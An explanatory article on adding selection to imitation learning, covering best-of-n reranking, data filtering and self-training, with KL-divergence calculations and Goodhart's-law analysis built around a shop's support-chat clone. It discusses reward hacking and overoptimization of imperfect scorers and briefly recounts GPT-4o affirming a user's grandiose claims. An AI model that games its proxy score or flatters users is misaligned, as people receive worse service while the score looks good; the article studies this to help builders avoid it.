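# Selection on top of imitation: best-of-n sampling, demonstration filtering and self-training

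## What imitation promises and where selection enters

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce a behavior from recordings of someone performing it. The simplest form, behavioral cloning, splits the recordings into pairs of a situation and the action the person took in it. The model assigns a probability to every possible action in that situation, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the person's action slightly more probable. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same procedure in the first phase of their training. Here the situation is a stretch of text, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the recordings are a very large body of human writing.

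Few builders use such a model exactly as this training leaves it. Most add a scorer, a program that rates the quality of data or outputs with a number, and then favor whatever scores high. Any such step is selection, whether it throws out badly rated training data or picks the best of several answers. The standard worry about selection is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. A score may track quality well enough until people start choosing things for their score. Pure imitation looks exempt because it has no quality score to optimize. Selection gives up part of that exemption in exchange for better results, and the practical question is how much selection an imitation model can take before a high score is no longer a good sign of quality.

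### A clone copies frequencies

Suppose a shop that sells furniture online has 200,000 transcripts of chats between customers and its human support agents, and clones the agents from them. When a parcel was late, the agents sent a replacement in 70 chats out of 100 and a refund in the other 30. Training grades the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the agent did. If the model puts probability p on a refund, its average grade over these chats is

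0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p),

and setting the derivative, 0.3/p − 0.7/(1 − p), to zero shows that the best p is 0.3. A model that offered a refund every time would get a grade of minus infinity, because it gave no probability at all to the replacements. It would get that grade even if a refund had been the better answer in every one of those chats. The formula has no term for which answer was better.

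So the finished clone offers refunds about 30% of the time, and it makes the agents' mistakes about as often as they do. The consequences are worse for language models. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that a model imitating internet text can reproduce falsehoods, offensive comments, people's private information and buggy code.

### The case that imitation escapes Goodhart's law

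Imitation training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded actions. This target avoids the problem described by Goodhart's law because the likelihood has a ceiling, which a model reaches only by acting as the agents act, with the same frequencies in the same situations. A larger network or more transcripts should therefore bring the model closer to the agents. A system that maximizes customer satisfaction has no such ceiling, and each gain in ability lets it find odder replies that score higher.

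Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, extend this argument to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did would be a very poor imitation, easy to distinguish from a human. They conclude that better imitation makes such a catastrophe less likely. The main objection comes from a forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a model that imitates human decisions well should recover something like the planning process behind them, and a planning process is itself an optimizer. Cohen and Hutter answer an argument of this kind by separating human planning from optimal planning. No person has ever planned like an unrestrained optimizer, so the two can be distinguished using the data. They also consider a dataset that contains only optimally planned actions, and reply that people in general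 cannot recognize such actions, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble it. That seems right for this extreme case, but it is less reassuring about milder filtering, which can shift what the model imitates without ever finding an optimal action.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a mathematical version of the claim. If an event would have been unlikely had the human acted the whole time, its probability stays below a definite bound when the paper's imitator acts instead. This cautious imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the human, weighted by how well each has predicted so far, and gives every action the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives it. Where the candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator hands the decision back to the human. The proof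 also requires that the list include the human's true way of acting. In the paper's toy simulation, which resembles the furniture shop, an imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator consulted the human about 490 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

In ordinary behavioral cloning, the clone cannot ask the human for help. It answers in every chat, including chats unlike any transcript, and one odd reply can lead the conversation somewhere no agent ever took it, where the next reply is more likely to go wrong too. Ross and Bagnell (2010), as summarized by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, showed that if the clone errs at a rate ε per action in the situations the human met, its error on its own path over an episode of T actions is at most T²ε. For chats of ten replies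 and one error per thousand replies, that limit is 0.1, compared with 0.01 if errors did not compound. A clone can therefore fail without any selection, but it fails because it copies the human inaccurately, and more accurate copying fixes that.

All of this holds only for outputs drawn from the imitator as it is, at the frequencies it learned. Even the common practice of lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely words even more likely, departs slightly from this condition.

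### What a satisfaction score changes

The furniture shop has a reason to break the condition, because a faithful clone gives average service. The shop trains a second model on customers' star ratings of past chats to predict how a customer will rate a reply from its text. The predicted rating is a proxy score for true quality, which here means solving the customer's problem honestly and at a price the shop can afford. For each incoming message, the shop draws 16 replies from the clone and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 16.

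Suppose the human agents never promised a refund without looking up the order, but the clone does so in one reply out of 100. That is rare enough for a test to miss. With 16 draws, the chance that at least one contains such a promise is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If customers love the promise and the proxy score ranks it above everything else, about 15% of them will get it. With 100 draws, about 63% would.

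*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect such leftovers. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which a model trains toward a reward, under a rule that keeps the model close to an imitator of trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to leave some probability on actions that those people would never take, because the data cannot rule them out. A reward-seeking process can then amplify that probability. Imitation training only ensures that the model gives reasonable probability to what people do, not that it gives none to what they never do. The paper shows that a policy can be arbitrarily close to the imitator, and the imitator can fit the trusted person arbitrarily well, while the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

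*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and selection does not trigger them all equally. Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, since selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, so this beats picking at random, but the chosen players will on average be worse than their height suggests. In the shop, the winner among 16 replies is chosen partly because it is good and partly because the score happened to overrate it.

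Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection reaches a region where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that measure wind speed and read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. Their readings predict storm damage well on ordinary days but not in a hurricane. The shop's satisfaction model has the same weakness, because it learned from ratings of ordinary agents' replies, which provide no evidence about a message that offers a refund, a voucher and a personal apology from the director.

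Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents exploit the proxy for their own aims.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that selection alone can produce regressional and extremal Goodhart, so these are the two effects to watch when a scorer is added to an imitator. The unselected clone avoids both. Without a score, nothing favors overrated replies, and the clone's replies are typical of what agents write. Demski and Garrabrant observe that typical outputs avoid the extremal effect. They add that the four Goodhart effects tend to appear one after another as optimization grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A team that tests its reranker with four draws may therefore see only a mild shortfall and conclude that the score is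 sound, without learning what happens at 400.

Satisfaction has misled model builders before. In an early experiment, OpenAI tuned GPT-2 to the preferences of paid labelers. For summaries, it had asked the labelers only to ensure accuracy, and they preferred sentences copied whole from the source text, so the model learned to copy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a more recent case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, affirmed a user's claim to feel like a god and a prophet. Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce this kind of agreement when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. Both models were trained on people's preferences, which is a heavier intervention than reranking. But the flaw lay in what people rated highly, so a reranker built on the same ratings would inherit it.

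### Four places where a score can enter

The shop has already selected its human demonstrations by hiring only some applicants, letting some agents go and keeping only certain transcripts. A builder therefore decides how much more selection to add and which score to select by.

Selection can first enter in the choice of training data. The shop can rank its 200,000 transcripts by satisfaction and clone only the top tenth. Training then matches frequencies as faithfully as before, but they are now the frequencies in the best-rated chats. These chats overrepresent customers who are easy to please, since a polite customer with a simple question gives five stars almost regardless of what the agent writes. Language model builders filter their data in the same way, on a much larger scale, when they run a quality classifier over web text and drop whatever falls below a threshold.

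Instead of discarding transcripts, the shop can weight them so that chats with higher scores have more influence on training. Every transcript stays in, including those about rare problems. If the weights rise steeply enough with the score, though, a few hundred chats have nearly all the influence and the result is close to filtering. A related method, which Korbak and colleagues call conditional training, uses the score as a label. A reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, scores the text, and the language model learns to predict text given its score. The model still trains on bad text, but with a label that marks it as bad, and a user can then ask for good text. Korbak and colleagues compared five training objectives on three tasks, and conditional training achieved the best available trade-off between following human preferences and keeping the model capable.

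The reranker in the running example is used at a later stage, after training, to choose among the clone's samples. It doesn't change the clone, so the shop can return to pure imitation by setting n to 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this method with a language model first trained on human-written demonstrations. They drew n answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. A larger reward model replaced the human judges, and by its scores the chosen answers first improved and then got worse as selection grew stronger.

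Finally, the shop can train on chosen samples. It saves the winning replies and fine-tunes the clone on this new, smaller set. The new model tends to write on its first attempt what the old one wrote only as the best of 16, so switching off the reranker no longer restores the agents' way of replying. The shop may then draw 16 replies from the new model, pick the winners and train again. Manheim and Garrabrant single out evolutionary selection as an important case of selection pressure because each generation grows out of the states selected in the one before. Repeated fine-tuning has the same structure, and small changes in each round can add up to a large one. After the first round, the model trains only on its own replies unless the shop mixes the agents' transcripts back in.

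The shop could use one satisfaction model at all four points. A type of reply that this model overrates would then pass the filter, get more weight in training, win the reranking and become the example that the next model imitates.

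## Measuring how much optimization a selection step adds

The furniture shop could rerank 16 replies for every message, or it could clone only the top tenth of its transcripts. Both steps favor what customers rate highly, but these settings are in different units, so the shop cannot tell from them which step moves the clone further from its starting point. The usual common unit is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the distribution after selection and the one before it, called the base distribution. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI uses this divergence to measure how much optimization a step has done.

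### KL divergence

To find the KL divergence, draw an output from the selected distribution, work out how many times likelier selection has made it, take the natural logarithm of that factor, and average over many such draws. As a formula,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the distribution after selection, Q is the base distribution, and the sum runs over all possible outputs x. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm.

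Suppose a selection step raises the clone's share of refunds for late parcels from 30% to 60%. The KL divergence of the selected distribution from the base is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19 nats. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the selected distribution contains something the base never produces. Selection can't make it infinite here because it only picks among the clone's own replies.

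### The best of n draws

For best-of-n, the calculation is easier using each reply's quantile u instead of its score, where u is the share of the clone's possible replies to that message that score lower. If the score is continuous, so that no two replies tie, the quantile of a single random reply is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n replies has a quantile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·uⁿ⁻¹.

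A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of a reply at quantile u. With 16 draws, the very best reply becomes 16 times as likely, and a reply in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

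because the average of ln u under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is −1/n. For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats.

Best-of-n sampling can make a reply at most n times as likely, because the chance that the reply appears among n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in one draw. This holds whether or not the score is continuous. With 16 draws, the clone's rare refund promise went from 1% to about 15%, close to the 16% cap.

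### The same calculation for a filter

A filter that keeps the top fraction f of the data multiplies each surviving transcript's share of the dataset by 1/f. The logarithm of this factor is the same for all of them, so KL = ln(1/f), and the likelihood ratio is at most 1/f. Keeping the top tenth gives ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is also the KL divergence of best-of-26. By this measure, the shop's filter is a stronger step than its reranker.

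| Draws n | KL divergence of best-of-n (nats) | Filter with the same KL keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | top 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | top 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | top 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | top 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | top 0.0045% |

For large n, the matching keep fraction is about 2.7/n. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so applying a lot of optimization with best-of-n takes a very large number of draws. The last row is the largest experiment that Gao and colleagues ran, and few products could generate 60,000 draws per answer.

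Two steps with equal KL can treat the data differently. The top-tenth filter removes everything below its threshold and weights everything above it equally. Best-of-26 returns something from the lower 90% in about 6% of cases, but it also returns something from the top 1% in 23% of cases, against 10% for the filter. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n with a method closely related to filtering that keeps drawing until a reply's score passes a threshold. The measure is win rate, the chance that the selected reply outscores a fresh draw from the base model. At 2.30 nats the win rate is 96.3% for best-of-26 and 95% for the threshold method. The threshold method needs only ten draws on average, so it may still be the better choice when computing is limited.

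### Scorers that only pass or fail

Many scorers do not rank replies at all. A unit test on a piece of code passes or fails, and the shop could have a program check whether a reply quotes the correct order number. Suppose a fraction p of the clone's replies pass. Best-of-n then returns a passing reply whenever at least one of the n draws passes, with probability s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Among the passing replies it has no preference, so their relative frequencies stay as they were. The KL divergence is

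s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

As n grows, s approaches 1 and the expression approaches its upper limit, ln(1/p). It levels off because further draws change almost nothing once nearly every returned reply passes. In the limit, the result is the same as filtering the replies and keeping only the fraction p that pass.

If one reply in five passes the order-number check, selection can add at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, of optimization. Sixteen draws reach 1.44 nats. At 64 draws, the formula for continuous scores would give 3.17 nats, almost twice the true value. The limit is higher for harder tests. If one reply in 1,000 passes, it is 6.91 nats, although getting near it would take thousands of draws.

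Ties and repeated outputs cause the same problem outside pass/fail tests, which researchers overlooked for some years. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) computed the KL divergence of its rerankers as ln n − (n − 1)/n, and several later papers did the same. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, which is a fair assumption for a paragraph of advice. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami's group found the formula too high with only about 20 draws. In general, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln(1/ε), where ε is the base probability of the top-scoring output. Because the formula is never too low, published curves that use it overstate how far best-of-n moved the model.

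### The most score for a given KL

If KL is a budget, one can ask which distribution gets the highest average score out of it. The answer is the exponential tilt. It multiplies the base probability of every output y by e^(β·r(y)), where r is the score and β sets the strength, and then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a proof that fits in a few lines. Call the base distribution Q and the tilt T, and let P be any other candidate. Writing out the definitions gives

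(average score under P) − KL(P‖Q)/β = (ln Z)/β − KL(P‖T)/β.

The first term on the right does not depend on P. The second is a penalty that vanishes only when P is the tilt, so the left side is largest at the tilt. A distribution with the same KL as the tilt and a higher average score would make the left side even larger, so no such distribution exists.

Best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, since its factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals n·e^((n−1)·ln u), which has strength n − 1 and ln u as the score. It therefore gets the highest possible average of ln u for its KL. Few people care about that average, but it is closely related to the win rate against the base model, which is the average of u itself. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the tilt that maximizes the win rate for a given KL. At equal KL, best-of-n's win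 rate is less than one percentage point below that tilt's. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins two times out of three, and shrinks as n grows.

The result is about rankings and need not carry over to the size of the score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose base probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-2 raises the average score from 0.086 to 0.145, with a KL divergence of 0.084 nats from the base distribution. A tilt with the same divergence reaches about 0.174. Much of best-of-2's divergence comes from replacing the worst output with the middle one, which raises the score only slightly. The paper proposes drawing n outputs and picking one with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is a temperature. At a fixed λ, the result approaches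 the ideal tilt as n grows, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

When scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting the distribution by a KL divergence of K nats raises the mean by σ√(2K) and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a model of this kind, no selection rule with the same KL budget can gain more. Best-of-16, at 1.84 nats, raises the average score by 1.77σ, against a limit of 1.92σ. These results assume that the score used for selection is the true quality. With an imperfect scorer, the paper finds a second limit, which depends on how many human comparisons were used to train the scorer.

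Trained models do not necessarily do as well as best-of-n sampling. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) describes a molecule generator trained to sample from a tilted distribution in a single pass. At the strongest tilts, best-of-n from the untilted generator still achieved a better trade-off between score and KL divergence, but it took n times as much compute. Reinforcement learning also produces a larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in score.

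### What a small KL can hide

A fine-tuned model can have a small KL divergence from its base model and still make a rare output far more likely, because KL is an average over outputs. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its clone, and in one chat out of 100 the new model sends a reply to which the old one gave a probability of one in a million. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses an approximation for this case: a model that switches to an output of base probability q in a fraction α of cases has a KL of about α ln(α/q). Here that is 0.01 × ln 10,000, or 0.09 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. Yet best-of-2 can at most double the probability of any reply, and fine-tuning has made this one 10,000 times as likely. The n-fold cap in best-of-n doesn't come from its KL, so a small KL doesn't guarantee a similar cap for a trained model.

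Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the base model's outputs are heavy-tailed, meaning that very high scores thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, then some distribution has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL from the base model. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly normal-looking scores. They also searched for token strings that one of these reward models would overrate. The strings they found were so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would produce a KL of about 13 nats but raise the average score by only 0.026.

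KL gives a loose bound on how much the average of a bounded quantity can change. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the average of a reward between 0 and R cannot rise by more than R√(KL/2). Any yes-or-no property of a reply, such as whether it promises a refund, counts as a reward between 0 and 1. At 0.09 nats, its frequency can therefore rise by at most 21 percentage points. At the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, the limit is 96 points, which rules out very little.

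Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods, though it gave them clean, predictable trends within a single method. A top-tenth filter and best-of-26 match in their distance from the base model, but not necessarily in how much harm they can do. Gui and colleagues also found that answer length varied widely between models in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect, even though any reader would notice the difference.

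The KL also depends on whether it is measured over one reply or a whole conversation. The 1.84 nats for best-of-16 are per reply. In a chat with ten replies, each reranked separately, the total KL can reach 18.4 nats, and the largest factor by which selection can raise an output's probability grows from 16 to 16¹⁰, about a trillion.

The unit causes a bigger problem for filters, because the shop filters whole transcripts but deploys a model that writes only the agent's replies. The filter's KL splits into a part for what customers wrote and a part for how agents answered. Since the top tenth overrepresents customers who are easy to please, most of the 2.30 nats may lie in the customers' part. The clone would then answer any given question much as before, and the filter would have changed the service far less than its KL suggests. If the rating depended on what agents wrote, their part could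 instead be large, and the keep fraction would be the same.

Training adds a further gap, because the model may not fully learn the distribution it trains on. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on best-of-n samples, which would reproduce best-of-n exactly with unlimited data, and saw only marginal improvement over the base model. The KL of a trained model therefore has to be estimated from its outputs. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) uses the usual method, which is to sample texts from the fine-tuned model and compare the probabilities that the new and old models give them. With 2,000 texts of 64 tokens each, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries had an estimated KL of 0.55 nats from the original. For best-of-64, the same paper used the formula and reported 3.17 nats.

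## When a higher score stops meaning a better result

The shop cannot tell from a KL divergence whether selection has improved the clone's replies. Whether it has depends on the scorer's error, which is how much the satisfaction model overrates or underrates a reply compared with its true quality. Moderate errors spread over all replies make selection less effective. Large errors on a few replies can make selection harmful, and the harm may show only after dozens of draws have gone well.

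### Noise makes the winner worse than its score

Suppose the quality of the clone's replies is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance a, and the satisfaction model adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance b. A reply with score s has some quality q, and its error makes up the rest, s − q. The probability of that combination is proportional to

exp(−q²/2a) × exp(−(s − q)²/2b).

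As a function of q this is again a normal curve, so its average lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives q/a = (s − q)/b, and therefore

expected quality = s × a/(a + b).

The fraction a/(a + b) is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If quality and error both have variance 1, the fraction is one half. The best of 10 replies then has an average score of about 2.18 and an average quality of about 1.09. The best of 100 has an average score of about 3.55 and an average quality of about 1.77. For the best of 1,000, the averages are about 4.58 and 2.29.

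Half of the winner's score is error, even though the errors average zero over all replies. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, and so pays too much.

In this model quality still rises with every increase in n, though more slowly than the score, so the curse does not make selection counterproductive. If the error had variance 4 instead of 1, the fraction would be one fifth and the best of 1,000 replies would have an average quality of 1.45 instead of 2.29, but the best of 10,000 would still be better on average. A noisier scorer of this kind only increases the number of draws needed to reach a given quality.

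### A rare reply that the scorer overrates

Now suppose that one in 1,000 of the clone's replies offers a refund, a voucher and a personal apology from the director. The satisfaction model always gives this reply a score of 10, but its true quality is −5 because the shop can't afford it. The other scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so none of them comes near 10. Best-of-n therefore returns this reply whenever it is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

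| Draws | Chance that the ruinous reply wins | Average score | Average quality | Average quality with noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.13 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.01 | −2.3 | 2.29 |

Quality peaks at about 1.27 with a little over 40 draws and falls below that of a randomly picked reply at around 350, while the average score keeps rising. A team that tried 10 draws and then 100 would see quality improve and might well wrongly conclude that 1,000 would be better still.

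The clone could already produce the ruinous reply before selection was added. Without a reranker, it sends that reply once in 1,000 chats, which lowers average quality by only 0.005. Selecting among 1,000 draws makes the reply 632 times as frequent. The reply is also hard to find beforehand. Including it lowers the correlation between score and quality over all replies only from 0.71 to 0.65, and a test on 200 replies has an 82% chance of missing it.

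### What an extreme score reveals about quality

Under normal noise, a very high score is good evidence of quality, but in the shop's second example a score of 10 proves the reply is terrible. Real scorers fall somewhere between, and the mathematical result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose half of the clone's replies solve the customer's problem and have quality 1, and the rest do not and have quality 0. The error in the score has the same distribution for both kinds. A reply that scores 10 is then either a good reply with an error of 9 or a bad reply with an error of 10, and the odds that it is good depend on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. The table gives the chance that a reply with a given score solved the problem when the errors are normal with variance 1, Laplace (an exponential curve on each side of zero)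 with scale 1, or Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail follows a power law.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

A bad reply needs one more unit of error than a good one to reach the same score. A normal curve shrinks by a larger factor with each unit, so that extra error becomes less plausible as the score grows. A Laplace curve shrinks by the same factor with every unit, so a score of 100 is no better evidence than a score of 3. A power law is nearly flat far out, where an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99. A very high score is then almost no evidence, and the chance that the reply is good falls back toward 50%, the same as for an unselected reply.

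Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Whether or Where?* for any bounded quality and any independent error with a regular tail. As n grows, the average quality of best-of-n approaches the best possible value if the error is normal, levels off below that value if the error is Laplace, and returns to the average of an unselected reply if the error is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, average quality must peak at some n if any n beats random choice.

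The theorem describes the limit as n grows, so the decline may appear only at very large n. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated up to 512 draws. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality clearly declined at all six correlations between score and quality that they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, though the same theorem applies. A higher correlation moved the peak to larger n and made the decline smaller, but did not remove it.

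El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn the same idea into a rule of thumb for filters. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. If the error follows a power law, they estimate that harm can begin once the keep fraction is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and quality before selection. With a correlation of 0.9, the shop should keep at least about the top half of its transcripts, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Its top-tenth filter would need a correlation of 0.995. If the error is normal, they estimate that a correlation of 0.99 allows a keep fraction as small as about two in 100 billion. So even a very high correlation is little help in judging how much selection is safe unless something is known about the tail of the error.

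### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Model builders often use a KL penalty to limit the damage from an imperfect scorer. They train the model to maximize its average score minus some multiple of its KL divergence from the base model. A theorem by Kwa and colleagues implies that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed.

Their proof constructs a distribution with a high average score and almost no KL divergence from the original. It takes all outputs with scores above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. This raises the average score by at least about c, because the added probability goes to scores of t or more. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased, which is at most (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the old probability of scoring above t. For an exponential tail, ln(1/p) grows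 in proportion to t, so the divergence stays constant as t increases. For a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero while the average score still rises by about c.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and take c = 5. With a threshold of 1,000, outputs scoring above the threshold go from one in a billion draws to 0.5% of draws. The average score rises by 7.5, and the KL divergence is about 0.07 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, the average score rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.87, that rise would require a KL divergence of at least 37.5 nats.

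This part of the argument assumes only that the base model's scores have a heavy tail and a finite average, and that the score depends on the finished text alone. The conclusion about quality also requires quality to be light-tailed. A small KL divergence then keeps average quality close to the base model's, and nearly all of the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They do not prove that training would find such a distribution, and they think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence.

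They prove that average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker if error and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. They also prove that when a filter keeps every output scoring above a threshold, raising the threshold returns the average quality of the surviving outputs to the unfiltered average if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, but keeps increasing it if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential.

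Kwa and colleagues found that scores from open reward models mostly looked normally distributed, which is only partly reassuring. A light tail in the scores suggests a light tail in the errors. But for Starling 7B, the larger of the two models, the normal-looking scores come from 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which contain little evidence about an output that appears once in 100,000. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings of tokens were ambiguous.

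These findings are hard to reconcile with the experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which quality fell as selection grew stronger, because independent light-tailed errors should not cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of quality. They also mention that a stronger search might have found heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

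### When bad replies have the noisier scores

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. Quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer is exactly right except on replies with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds normal error with variance 4. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet when the threshold is high enough, nearly every reply above it is a mediocre one with a large error, because exceptionally good replies are much rarer than large errors. As the threshold rises, average quality goes to 0, the same as with no selection.

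Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that when the scorer's error is normally distributed but its spread depends on the reply's quality, best-of-n with many draws returns replies of the quality at which the spread is largest. If the scorer is least reliable about the worst replies, it therefore returns the worst replies. In a simulation of this kind, best-of-n did worse than random choice. In one of the cases where quality declined, the scorer still ranked a random pair of replies correctly 83% of the time.

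For questions with a right answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. With two draws, selection helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many draws the spread matters more than the average. If both groups have normal scores, correct answers with the higher mean and incorrect answers with the larger standard deviation, the incorrect side catches up at roughly

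n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers differ by 1, and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7, but if theirs is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A small error in estimating the spreads can therefore change the prediction by a factor of hundreds. The formula compares the typical best scores of the two groups, so n* shows roughly where those scores cross, not the exact best n.

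Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, using six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores throughout, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This combination could explain why quality declines under scorers that look light-tailed.

The error can also rise or fall with quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the normal model to this case. If c is the covariance between quality and error, the factor that converts a high score into expected quality becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which equals the earlier a/(a + b) when c is zero. Suppose the satisfaction model underrates the best replies because they are honest about delays, which customers resent. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −1/4, and each draw after the first lowers expected quality. The paper excludes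 such cases by assuming that quality varies more than the error does.

Under that assumption they find only what they call benign Goodhart. Among the highest-scoring replies, the correlation between score and quality goes to zero, but quality still rises without limit. In the first example, where both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.71 over all replies and only about 0.25 among those that score above 4.58, yet these replies have higher average quality than any lower-scoring group. A correlation near zero among the top-scoring replies therefore doesn't show that selection has gone too far.

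In their other case, quality follows an exponential distribution, so it is never below zero, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be larger for low-quality outputs. As the score threshold rises, average quality falls toward its minimum of zero, which they call strong Goodhart. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because very large errors then come only from the very worst outputs. Doubling the threshold divides average quality by 4 with a tail exponent of 3, and by 16 with an exponent of 5. A lighter tail reduces the risk when error is independent of quality, but can increase it when the two are linked.

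### How many times quality can turn

In the shop's example, quality rose, peaked and then fell for good. Theorem 1 of Khalaf and colleagues states that, as selection gets stronger, average quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The theorem covers any family of selection rules with a strength setting, such as n in best-of-n, that meets two conditions. Raising the strength must shift probability steadily toward higher-scoring outputs, and the relative rate at which an output gains probability must increase with its score. True quality must also have an upper and a lower limit, which Khalaf and colleagues justify by noting that people give ratings on finite scales.

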